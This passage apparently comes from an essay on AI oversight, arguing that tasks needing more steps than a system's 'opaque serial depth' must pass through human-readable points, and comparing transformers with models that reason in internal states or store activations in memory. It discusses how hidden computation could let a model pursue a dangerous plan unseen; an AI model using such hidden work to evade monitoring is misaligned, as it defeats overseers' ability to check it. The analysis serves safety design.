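A more general principle holds for any architecture. If a task needs more sequential steps than the system's opaque serial depth, some of the work must pass through a point that people can read. This follows almost directly from the definition, so it doesn't rule out any designs by itself. It becomes informative when an engineer fills in the depth of a particular design, as she would fill in the temperatures in Carnot's formula. The depth is 4,920 for the 60-layer transformer and 4.9 million for the version that reasons in internal states. In the second case, the principle is still true but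 offers hardly any protection.

She would also need to know how many steps a dangerous plan takes, which nobody knows. The principle is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for showing that one of them is safe. It supports keeping the readable points in a system close together, whether or not the system is a transformer. That counts against giving a model a memory that stores activations instead of text, because the model could add to its hidden work every time it used the memory. The principle also raises the question of whether anyone could read the predicted states of the world that LeCun's proposed systems would search through.

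Following this advice may be expensive. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. A company that keeps its model's reasoning in text could give up savings of that size while its competitors take them, which is a good argument for the kind of standard Kokotajlo wants.
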